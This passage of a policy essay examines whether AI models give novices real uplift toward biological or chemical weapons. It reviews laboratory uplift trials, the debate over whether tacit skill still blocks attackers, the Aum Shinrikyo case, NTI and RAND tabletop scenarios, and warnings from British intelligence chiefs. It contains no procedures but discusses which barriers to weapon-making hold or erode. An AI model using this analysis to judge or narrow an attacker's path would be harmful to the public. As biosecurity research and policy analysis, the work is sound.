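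The team offered everyone the same five tasks, harmless stand-ins for skills a virologist needs. After a compulsory first exercise, participants chose which tasks to attempt, but one core task was open only to those who had succeeded at another, so not everyone tried all five. Participants had goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions and no help from staff. Those who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model. Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks.

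Four people with models did so (5.2%), and so did five without (6.6%). The risk ratio is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.052 ÷ 0.066 = 0.79

The estimated ratio of 0.79 would mean that models made people about a fifth less likely to succeed, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without a model is 6.6%, the trial is compatible with a true rate with models of anything from under 2% to about 17%. With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out that models greatly reduce people's chances or that they multiply them by more than two and a half. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the trial would have appeared to show a small benefit.

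The team had expected more successes. It chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

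Active Site's own summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The trial supports that better if "large" refers to a difference in percentage points than if it refers to a ratio. The forecasters expected a gain of 15 percentage points. A rough calculation from the counts puts the real difference between 10 points worse and 7 points better, so a gain of that size looks very unlikely. But the forecasters' two figures also imply a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. Nearly everyone failed, with or without a model, so the trial gives a much less clear estimate of how far a model multiplies a small chance of success, which planners who worry about rare successes need to know.

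The team later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. The estimated ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which still includes no effect. The estimated probability that AI models help at all was about 86%. The pooled estimate uses many more successes than the main result, because many people finished one or two tasks. It changes the best guess from AI models slightly hindering people to modestly helping them. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the result depends on treating different tasks as comparable.

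Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in a chain would overstate what the trial found. For three tasks this gives 2.9, but the same statistical model estimated 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks together.

Smaller results point the same way. On one of the core tasks, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that evidence is limited because people chose whether to keep coming, and one significant result among several tasks could be luck. The team also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who got that far was higher with models than without. Models seem to have helped people start and keep going more than they helped them finish.

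For a scenario about hands-on work, it seems sensible for planners to do the calculation twice, once with a ratio of 1 and once with about 2.6. If the two results lead to different decisions, the choice depends on something this trial could not settle.

AISI also reports from its own laboratory studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a language model. It has published no success rates from these studies, and uplift cannot be calculated without a rate for people who had no model. AISI also reports that participants who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, but Active Site looked for the same pattern on one task and did not find it. Even if the pattern is real, the extra interaction may not be the cause, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

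### Why the screen and the bench disagree

The ratio was about 3.5 on a computer but may be close to 1 in a laboratory. Both studies gave people access to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models in one study can't explain the difference. The explanation has to lie in the tasks, the people or the way the researchers counted.

Part of the explanation is that a novice can succeed at a computer-based task by copying the model's correct answer. In the laboratory, the novice still has to act on that answer, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. They suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

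Counting only people who finish every task also hides help with single steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, and so a 6.4% chance of completing all three. If a model doubles the chance at the first task to 80% and does nothing for the others, the chance of completing all three rises to 12.8%. In a trial the size of Active Site's, that is about ten people instead of five, a difference that random variation could easily produce or hide.

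The baseline matters here too, as the computer-based study happened to show. The one exception among its eight sets was a long virology design problem, for which everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. People without models scored 0.58 and people with them scored 0.53, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper had already provided much of the help a model would have given, since participants only had to read it rather than search for it. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by models make the result less reliable, but it suggests that part of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right source quickly, which is less useful to someone who already has the source.

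Novices also used the models poorly. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 0.49, while novices with models scored 0.25. They would often have scored higher by giving a model the question and copying its answer. The laboratory participants also often could not get accurate answers to technical questions, partly because of the models themselves. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

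### What newer models leave unknown

Active Site's participants left the laboratory in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Developers had released newer models by then, and many more since. A careful hands-on trial takes most of a year from planning to publication, so its results will nearly always describe models that people have stopped using. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

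Better models should give fewer wrong answers, which would remove one of the reasons novices failed. Changes in how people use models could matter as much. If models alone outscore novices who use them, then an AI agent that does the computer-based steps itself, without relying on a novice to ask good questions, could raise performance even with no gain in underlying knowledge. But neither change would give novices hands-on laboratory skill, and no published trial has been large enough to show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from lacking it.

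AISI's newest work in this area, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (26 October 2026), introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological design tools from limited public information. Some developers withhold details of such tools to prevent misuse, and that protection weakens if an agent can fill in the gaps. Because the test measures what agents can do by themselves, it is relevant to who might obtain a specialised tool but does not measure how much a novice would gain from having one.

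The trials also provide little evidence about people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. This is plausible, and it would matter a great deal because a group that attempts an attack may well include someone with a science degree, but the evidence is limited. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped, but it checked this on only one task and had excluded anyone with real laboratory experience. It also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which people acting alone would have to find themselves.

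Some of these gaps may narrow. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models. To measure uplift, those trials will need a group of people working without a model, which its planning study lacked, and that group will need to be large enough that a result doesn't depend on one or two successes.

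## Whether hands-on skill still protects

Nearly everyone in Active Site's eight-week trial failed to finish the core tasks, whether or not they used an AI model. One explanation is that laboratory work takes skill that can't be learned from reading. If so, novices may keep failing no matter how good the models become.

1. Making a biological weapon requires practical skill that a novice does not have.
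2. People cannot pass that skill on in text.
3. A language model gives its users only text.

A language model therefore cannot give a novice the skill directly, but the novice could still gain it through practice, which a model might speed up by explaining what went wrong. The argument therefore also assumes that a novice working alone and in secret cannot practise enough before giving up or getting caught. Much of the disagreement is about this assumption.

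### Four hundred pages of instructions

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher, traces the idea that science depends on unwritten know-how mainly to Michael Polanyi. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) gives an example from physics. In the 1980s and 1990s, American and British laboratories could not reproduce the measurements that Moscow physicists reported for the quality of sapphire, and mistrust grew. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting scientist from the Moscow team showed British colleagues how it had hung the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from the scientists' own skin. The other laboratories had used animal grease. The trick is easy to write down, but the British physicists still needed about a year of practice to match the results.

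Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has done much to apply the idea to weapons, drawing on interviews with scientists from the former US and Soviet programmes. Veterans of the American programme told her that they had worked for about two decades before they felt they understood their agents well enough to use them as weapons, she says in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

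Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence is a weapon that one Soviet institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that the plant received samples and extensive instructions, which she puts at 400 pages in the interview. Its staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took three more years, for a total of five, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

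Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, concludes that some knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, and some to teams, so that no single member has all of it. How managers run a programme therefore matters as much as whom they hire. She found that secrecy makes a programme harder to run well, because leaders who fear discovery keep their staff apart, which stops people from learning from each other, and tend to promote the loyal over the competent.

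This is strong evidence against the idea that instructions are enough. If trained staff with 400 pages of instructions and state support got stuck, a novice with a chatbot seems unlikely to do better. But the Soviet plant was trying to mass-produce a military weapon, and a terrorist may settle for much less. The political scientist Jacques Hymans raised this problem in a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, for *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). He complained that she never defines success. An army wants predictable effects and safety for its own troops, so a programme that fails by an army's standards could still kill a great many civilians. Hymans pointed to an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 that might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been different. By the book's account,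 the Soviets began large-scale tests of that weapon only in the late 1980s, years after the release.

In the same review, Hymans called the idea of a lone terrorist making such a weapon in a basement a "complete Hollywood fantasy". He argued that nobody can judge how well a barrier works without first specifying what it is supposed to prevent.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides have to explain the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and it had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult made repeated biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, but as far as anyone knows they hurt nobody. Its nerve-agent attacks in 1994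 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

Defenders of the tacit-knowledge argument treat Aum's biological failure as close to proof, because the cult had money, buildings, some scientific training and years of determination. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed cult members, said at the launch of his study that biological weapons work takes a "hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the cult's biological programme had trained with viruses, but the cult was working with bacteria. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the cult lost some of its skill when it moved its operations out of Tokyo.

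But Aum failed for so many reasons that it is hard to say how much the lack of skill mattered. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that specialised tacit knowledge was important, but that the group's bungling did about as much damage as the difficulty of the work. Its members had short attention spans and skimped on technical problems. Senior figures exaggerated their progress to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. About a dozen insiders carried out the crimes themselves, and even drove the trucks. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Removing any one of these causes might have changed nothing, because the others would have remained. Bleek warns that a later group could be less inept.

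It is just as hard to guess what a chatbot would have changed. A good one might have caught some of the cult's mistakes. But Asahara's lieutenants might have ignored it as they ignored other advice, since their exaggerated reports to him did not come from a lack of information.

Aum's leader, Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a ruse to lure groups like his into wasting their time. But according to Philip Egert's review in the same roundtable, al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that his organisation became interested in such weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce. Officials who overstate how easy a weapon is to make may therefore encourage someone to try.

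### How much skill, and how long it takes to learn

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published in October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, with four colleagues, dispute the premise that a novice lacks the skill that matters. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together abilities that differ enormously in difficulty, and they order these abilities by how long a beginner takes to acquire them.

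| Ability | Time to acquire, as Jia and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the abilities at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but deny that every dangerous outcome requires them. They argue that ordinary people can acquire the other abilities, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in biological engineering each year.

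Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them learned with teachers, in working laboratories and without having to hide. Active Site's trial is closer to the case in question, since its participants had no teachers. Few of them finished all the core tasks, but more than half succeeded at one. This fits a view between the two sides, in which a beginner can learn single skills in weeks but needs much longer to combine them.

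Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's writing suggests two further replies. She argues that a procedure always needs adapting in a new place, because water, equipment and people differ. If she is right, nobody can stop at the third row of the table. She also objects to judging the danger by the early stages alone, because each later stage requires different expertise. A person working alone would have to acquire all of it, and a team would have to combine its members' expertise.

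The two sides probably disagree mainly because they have different projects in mind. Jia and colleagues consider the least that could do serious harm, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a whole weapons programme. Her history can't settle what the minimum is, because the programmes she studied mostly aimed for more than that. But SecureBio's essay does not show that a novice could reach the minimum either. Showing that in public would mean describing how to do it, so outsiders have to take part of the case on trust.

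### Whether words can carry it

Brent and McKelvey dispute the premise that people cannot put hands-on skill into text. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper from December 2025, they argue that developers understate the risk in their safety assessments because they assume that tacit knowledge protects us. They break the skill needed to complete a difficult technical project into choosing between alternatives, working around practical limits and responding when something fails. They think that someone can describe each of these in words, and that a model can therefore give advice on it.

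Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb without formal scientific training. He learned from online sources, kept notes and solved unexpected problems. They claim his work was more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory.

Breivik is a good counterexample to the claim that complex technical work always requires an apprenticeship, but he is a weaker guide to biology. Living organisms are less predictable than chemicals, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses, so a count of difficult steps may miss what makes the work hard. He is also one man who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up. He used the internet before chatbots existed. If text was enough for him, a model would have added less in his case than it would have to for Brent and McKelvey's conclusion to hold.

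Brent and McKelvey also draw on conversations with three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that the models gave accurate guidance on a test case in virology, and they conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user to a weapon. But they tested the advice, not whether a novice could act on it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accuses such critics of defining tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that scientists happen not to have written down. Jia and colleagues list three kinds: judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't, bodily skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge that a group shares. A model can plausibly help with expert judgement, because some of it is already in print and the model can find it. It can do much less about muscle memory, and a person working alone has no group to learn from. Revill and Jefferson, who complain that security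 debates neglect tacit knowledge, also think that information technology has partly eroded it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much of the remaining tacit knowledge a particular attacker would need.

She also replies that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. She notes that recent experiments have found critical errors in AI-written laboratory instructions that a non-expert would miss. This was a strong point against the models of 2024 and 2025, but it concerns the models' accuracy, which developers can improve even if novices gain no hands-on skill.

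### Fifty-six people, or twenty-nine

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND went back to the Active Site trial to find out where participants with AI models had gone wrong. They read transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one of the core tasks, which began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer and then required them to carry out the plan by hand.

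Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested supplies. The original analysis counted 56 of these as past the planning step, because their requests included the right items. Only 12 people went on to succeed, which is 21% of 56, so the hands-on step looked like the main obstacle.

But many people had requested both right and wrong items, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right items with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

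Some of what had looked like a lack of skill was therefore bad planning, and the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices don't notice a model's mistakes. It also makes the trial weaker evidence that a lack of hands-on skill stops people, since a wrong plan fails even when a skilled person carries it out.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the hands-on step "could be as high as" 41%. The caution is necessary because the people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work, and those who planned badly might have failed even with a workable plan. If all 60 had started with a workable plan, the number of successes could have been anywhere from 12 to about 25. The lower figure is the actual result and assumes that none of the other 31 would have managed the hands-on step. The higher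 figure assumes that they would have done as well as the 29 who had a workable plan, and it would be 32% of everyone with a model. Active Site reports that 18% of the internet-only group succeeded at this task, so under that generous assumption the models would have given real uplift where the trial found none.

Even then, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Some may have run out of time, but many of the others probably lacked the skill.

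The 2026 models give advice without these mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. But no novice in the trial carried out the 2026 models' advice at a bench, so the reanalysis cannot show that newer models would have produced more successes. The researchers say only that future trials could find greater uplift.

It seems safest for planners to treat the need for skill as a delay of uncertain length. A group that has to practise for a year gives suppliers, relatives and police a year to notice something, but the delay protects people only if someone acts on what they notice. Aum's neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in 1993, and police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

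## The scenarios that security bodies have used

Official warnings about AI and biological and chemical weapons came before detailed scenarios. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess whether people could misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to consult AI companies, academics and government scientists. DHS finished its report in April 2024 and published it that June. The department concluded that AI might make it easier for attackers at every skill level to conceive and carry out an attack. It also warned that the rules on biological and chemical security already had gaps, and that wider use of AI could make deliberate misuse and dangerous research accidents more likely.

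DHS had little experimental evidence, and what existed concerned AI models from 2023. Its report was also a general assessment rather than a planning scenario. Officials can learn from it that barriers may fall for everyone, but not whether to prepare for a state, a cult or a lone amateur, or which decision they will face first.

### A pandemic that starts in Ankovia

A tabletop exercise makes such choices concrete by having participants play decision makers and discuss a scenario as it unfolds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, held one in February 2025 with the Munich Security Conference, an international security forum. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario and the 14 participants' reactions to it. The participants included a Tsinghua University scholar, the director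 of the German armed forces' microbiology institute and two senior people from a company that makes synthetic DNA.

The attackers are a well-funded extremist group in the fictional country of Ankovia. Some are trained microbiologists and virologists, and they expect to survive the disaster they cause. They use biological design tools, rather than a chatbot, to help engineer a virus. Scientists developing a vaccine also use AI to speed up their work.

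| Stage | Fictional date | Cases | Deaths | What the players discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | What design tools are, and the lack of safeguards on them |
| 2 | 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The particular risks and benefits of these tools |
| 3 | 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | How to prevent another such pandemic |

At the first stage, cases appear in several Ankovian cities at once and scientists find signs that the pathogen was engineered. Four weeks later, the World Health Organization has declared a pandemic emergency and investigators have identified the group. A year after that, a vaccine is starting to reach people, and the players become members of an international commission of inquiry. The scenario was not meant as a forecast, so the fact that no such outbreak happened on the real 15 July 2026 doesn't count against it.

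The casualty figures look exact because they come from a mathematical model. Models of this type divide a population into groups, such as the infected and the recovered, and calculate how many people move between them over time. The modellers treated six regions of the world separately and used data from real outbreaks and from Covid-19 restrictions. But they started the calculation after infections had already reached countries worldwide, so the figure of 60 million deaths assumes that the attackers had succeeded up to that point. It doesn't account for the chance that the group would quarrel, that an informer would expose it, or that the virus wouldn't work.

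Deaths rise from 1.5% of cases at the first stage to 7% at the third, so an official who judged the disease by its first figures would have underestimated its deadliness by a factor of almost five. Part of the rise is probably due to the delay between falling ill and dying, and hospitals in the scenario also run short of ventilators.

### What the players agreed on

The players made decisions about rules, especially about how to prevent the misuse of design tools without holding up useful science. They did not have to close a border or share out ventilators.

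Severance and colleagues draw six findings from the discussion. They conclude that the scenario is plausible enough to justify action soon, and that AI is both lowering barriers and raising the maximum harm. They also find that existing security arrangements can't cope with AI-enabled biological threats, although there are many points at which someone could intervene. In their view, developers of biological AI tools can take the lead in making those tools safer, governments need an official international forum on the risks, and any controls should preserve the benefits of the technology.

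The organisers wrote the scenario, so the finding that it is plausible needs outside evidence. The players compared the scenario's group with Aum Shinrikyo and with al-Qaeda's weapons programme. They said that such groups had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities stopped them first. This oversimplifies Aum's case, since its own blunders caused much of its failure.

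The players agreed that scientific barriers are falling but disagreed about how much protection remains. They broadly thought that only technically sophisticated actors could make such a virus with today's design tools, but that less skilled actors might soon be able to. They imagined a user describing a goal to a language model, which would then direct design tools and robotic laboratories with little human involvement. Several said that physical materials and the tacit knowledge needed to use them would still be obstacles. The discussion in Munich could not settle this dispute, which also divides Ben Ouagrham-Gormley from her critics.

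The players also disagreed about states. One argued that governments usually have the expertise for biological weapons and so need AI less. Another thought that non-state groups would gain more from AI for attack and states more for defence, since states can use it to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Bajema and Zarka's interviewees, by contrast, expected well-staffed states to gain the most from AI.

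Nobody supported a "wait and see" approach, probably in part because the session opened with a pandemic already under way. A player who thought the attack would never happen would have had little to contribute.

Participants wanted any intervention to be narrow. They favoured acting at the few most critical steps towards a weapon, and designing separate measures for states, sophisticated groups and less capable people. They also suggested borrowing from regulators who have had to adapt to fast-changing industries, such as banking and cybersecurity. They warned that hasty measures could create a false sense of security.

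The organisers asked them to consider six ways of preventing the misuse of design tools.

| Measure | How the players received it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access, which makes users show a legitimate purpose | Most promising; moderately to highly effective, and feasible | It must stay fair to researchers from all regions |
| Incentives, such as research grants that depend on following safety rules | Supported | They work best within one country |
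| Automatic screening of what the tools produce | Medium to high effectiveness, medium feasibility | The technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce | They may not deter determined attackers |
| Punishments for misuse | Sharply divided | Countries may never agree on enforcement |
| Controls on the data used to train the tools | Least support; low feasibility | Much of the data is already public |

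Managed access came out best, but this scenario is a hard test for it because credential checks work best against people without credentials, and the fictional group had trained scientists. A planner would want to know whether a measure could have stopped this particular group, and its general effectiveness doesn't settle that.

The players' faith in self-regulation also deserves some caution. Several held up the makers of synthetic DNA as a model because those companies set voluntary screening standards, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and to influence future rules. Two of the 14 players worked in that industry. They know it well but are not neutral judges of how far other industries should copy it. The players also recognized that academic developers, who are used to sharing their tools openly, might resist similar limits, and that AI might advance faster than a scientific community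 can agree on norms.

The players wanted an international forum that could assess threats and discuss red lines, meaning levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate intervention. They didn't want a new formal regime, so the forum could advise governments but would have no power to compel them. They thought that existing regimes, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, lacked the technical expertise and agility for the job.

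The four recommendations are Severance and colleagues' own, and the players may not agree with them. Severance and colleagues call for more funding for research on safeguards, national AI security institutes whose work covers biology, an international platform for spreading good practice, and wider use of AI against disease. They include managed access, the players' favourite option, as a subject for research rather than as a rule for governments to adopt. They suggest building the platform on NTI's own forum, so a government would want to compare this option with the alternatives before paying for it.

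### RAND's accident and the race that follows

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises involving 119 officials, analysts and specialists. The exercises belong to a series on how the United States should prepare for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In the scenario, called Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model generated. The virus causes a pandemic, and several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND assumed far more of AI than the uplift trials have tested, since the model in the scenario creates a new threat instead of answering a beginner's questions.

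The exercises use the "Day After" format, which RAND researchers developed in the 1990s to study nuclear proliferation. In the classic version, players first advise the president during an imagined crisis some years in the future. They then return to the present and work out what the government could do now to avoid the crisis or prepare for it better.

RAND repeated its scenario with about 12 people in each run, so it could see which advice recurred with different participants and what made that advice change. NTI held a single session, so it is harder to separate the lessons of its scenario from the opinions of its 14 participants.

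Shenk and colleagues found that players' threat assessments and policy recommendations consistently depended on their judgements about a few issues. One was whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer for biological threats. A force multiplier makes existing weapons programmes faster or better, while a game changer alters who can have such a programme or what the weapons can do. In an invented example, a government is watching five programmes that each need ten years to succeed. If AI halves the time, intelligence officers have the same five targets but only five years. If AI lets 50 groups that nobody is watching start programmes, more of the same intelligence work will miss most of them. Two advisers who agree on everything that has happened in the scenario can therefore recommend very different budgets because they disagree about which effect AI will have.

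Players also had to judge whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting a model can hold back attackers whom nobody has identified, if only a few organisations have a copy. Once anyone can download the model, restrictions can do little, and the government has to find the attackers.

The race made players consider escalation and deterrence. A government that learns of a rival's AI-designed weapon has to decide what it will tolerate, what it will punish and how to make its threats believable. The accident makes this harder, because a country that has just lost many people to a virus may not believe the release was accidental. Players also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, much as NTI's participants did.

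These points of disagreement may be more useful to planners than the recommendations. Where the advice depends on the answer to one question, better evidence on that question is worth funding. The uplift trials are only partial evidence on whether AI is a game changer, because they measured help for novices and not for weapons programmes.

RAND's players named better biosurveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. Biosurveillance is the continuous search for signs of an outbreak in health and environmental data. The scenario may have influenced their choice, since people who have just been through an imagined pandemic are likely to want earlier warning of the next one. RAND could test this by giving similar players a scenario with a tip about a weapons programme but no outbreak. Biosurveillance would still be useful against natural disease, but it can't detect a programme that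 has released nothing. In that scenario, the players' other proposals, to monitor the spread of these weapons and strengthen intelligence work, would matter more. Shenk and colleagues also suggest playbooks, which are procedures agreed in advance, for using these capabilities.

### The missing novice

Much of the public debate is about one untrained person with a chatbot, but neither exercise tests that case. NTI's attackers had scientific training, money and specialised tools. RAND's crisis began with an accident and involved a race among states and groups. The 60 million deaths in NTI's scenario therefore don't indicate what a novice could do.

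Scenario writers have understandable reasons for leaving out the novice. A scenario that needs a pandemic also needs someone capable of causing one, and senior leaders are unlikely to travel to Munich to discuss an amateur who fails. On present evidence, though, a novice who tries will most likely fail. A scenario about a novice would also test different people, and ministers might hardly appear in it. A supplier would have to decide whether to follow up on an odd order. An AI company would have to decide whether a user's questions justified telling the police, knowing that most people who ask similar questions are probably harmless. A police officer would need to know which laboratory could test a sample, and how quickly.

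No exercise can show how likely its scenario is. The virus escaped in all ten of RAND's runs because the escape was in the script. NTI's participants called their scenario realistic, but they could have given that expert opinion without an exercise, and perhaps more soberly without the vivid story. Organisers could check whether the story swayed players by asking each of them for the scenario's probability before and after the session. Any rise would measure how persuasive the story was, unless the players had learned something new from one another.

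Exercises provide better evidence about the people who take part and the institutions they work in. If a dozen senior officials cannot agree on who would lead an investigation, that gap exists outside the exercise too, and the government can fix it without knowing how likely an attack is. A disagreement that recurs across groups also deserves attention, because it would probably cause delays in a real crisis.

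### What the heads of MI5 and MI6 have said

Intelligence agencies study real attackers, so their judgements can supply some of what an exercise leaves out. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of the UK's domestic security service, MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens. He said this had not happened yet, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He also feared that AI could make "comparatively low sophistication actors" more capable unless governments introduced effective safeguards.

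Unlike the two exercises, that last warning concerns people with little skill. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, considers well-resourced groups and states the more immediate concern because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). Her view supports NTI's choice of attackers.

McCallum's claims also rest on different kinds of evidence. MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He also fears biological weapons made with AI, but the cases MI5 has caught aren't evidence that terrorists are close to an AI-designed disease. Uplift for unskilled people depends on safeguards that governments can still influence. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that McCallum, after 30 years in the service, described himself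 as "not easy to alarm". His judgement may draw on secret reports, which is a reason to take it seriously but also means that outsiders can't check it.

In the same speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. It draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, and he said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". Constantin notes that it is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats.

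The new centre could produce something close to the threat assessment that Arnold and Mauroni want, one that goes beyond proof of concept. It may also make such an assessment less likely to come too late, because AISI's testers can report what the latest models can do before anyone misuses them. If the centre and AISI work together, an assessment could draw on evidence about both what models can do and who wants to use them.

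McCallum said the centre would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. Ministers need one place to ask, but the centre would help planners more by reporting disagreements among specialists than by settling on one view too early. Specialists still disagree about matters as basic as how much protection the need for hands-on skill provides, and Britain went into the Covid-19 pandemic relying too heavily on one shared scenario.

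The centre's remit is much wider than weapons. Farah Pandith, an extremism specialist, welcomes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), but her main example is the AI newsreader that Islamic State supporters created for their propaganda videos. She says AI's barriers to entry are low. This is true of propaganda, because the software produces the finished video, but an attacker who gets a text about a weapon still has to overcome the physical barriers.

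MI6, the foreign intelligence service, is watching for the same danger abroad. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) reports that Metreweli told the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026 that the agency was tracking the risk of rogue actors using AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. She also told the audience to prepare for a period of disruption from cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) adds that she saw an urgent need for mechanisms to keep AI's capabilities from surging beyond human control. Her statement is evidence that MI6 is looking for weapons plots involving AI, but weaker evidence that it has found any, because an agency can track a risk for years without finding a plot.

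Metreweli's list included chemical weapons, which neither the NTI exercise nor Viral Uplift covers. Both scenarios depend on a virus that spreads from person to person across the world, and a chemical cannot spread that way.

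## Why chemical weapons need scenarios of their own

A contagious virus spreads from person to person, but a chemical harms only the people it reaches. If every patient infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round of infection, whereas 40 people poisoned in one building remain 40. The attacker's supplies and the number of people nearby therefore limit the casualties in a chemical scenario. Planners can't reach the 60 million deaths in NTI's exercise by extending the scenario for another year. Some biological weapons, including toxins, don't spread between people either, so scenarios about them are closer to the chemical kind.

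The response changes as well. In the weekend-laboratory example, 240 patients went to six hospitals over nine days, and the health authority's problem was noticing them. In a chemical version, 40 people might collapse within an hour, and it would be obvious without laboratory tests that something was wrong. Paramedics and firefighters would have to decide whether it was safe to approach, whom to decontaminate first and how large an area to clear. Better biosurveillance, which RAND's players considered the most urgent need, would add little. Protective equipment, training and treatments stored nearby would matter much more.

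With chemical weapons, most of the useful warning signs also come earlier. In an epidemic, doctors can still limit the harm after the first odd cases appear, but in a sudden poisoning nearly all the victims may fall ill at once. So it is even more important for a chemical scenario to begin with the warning signs before the attack.

### A record of small attacks

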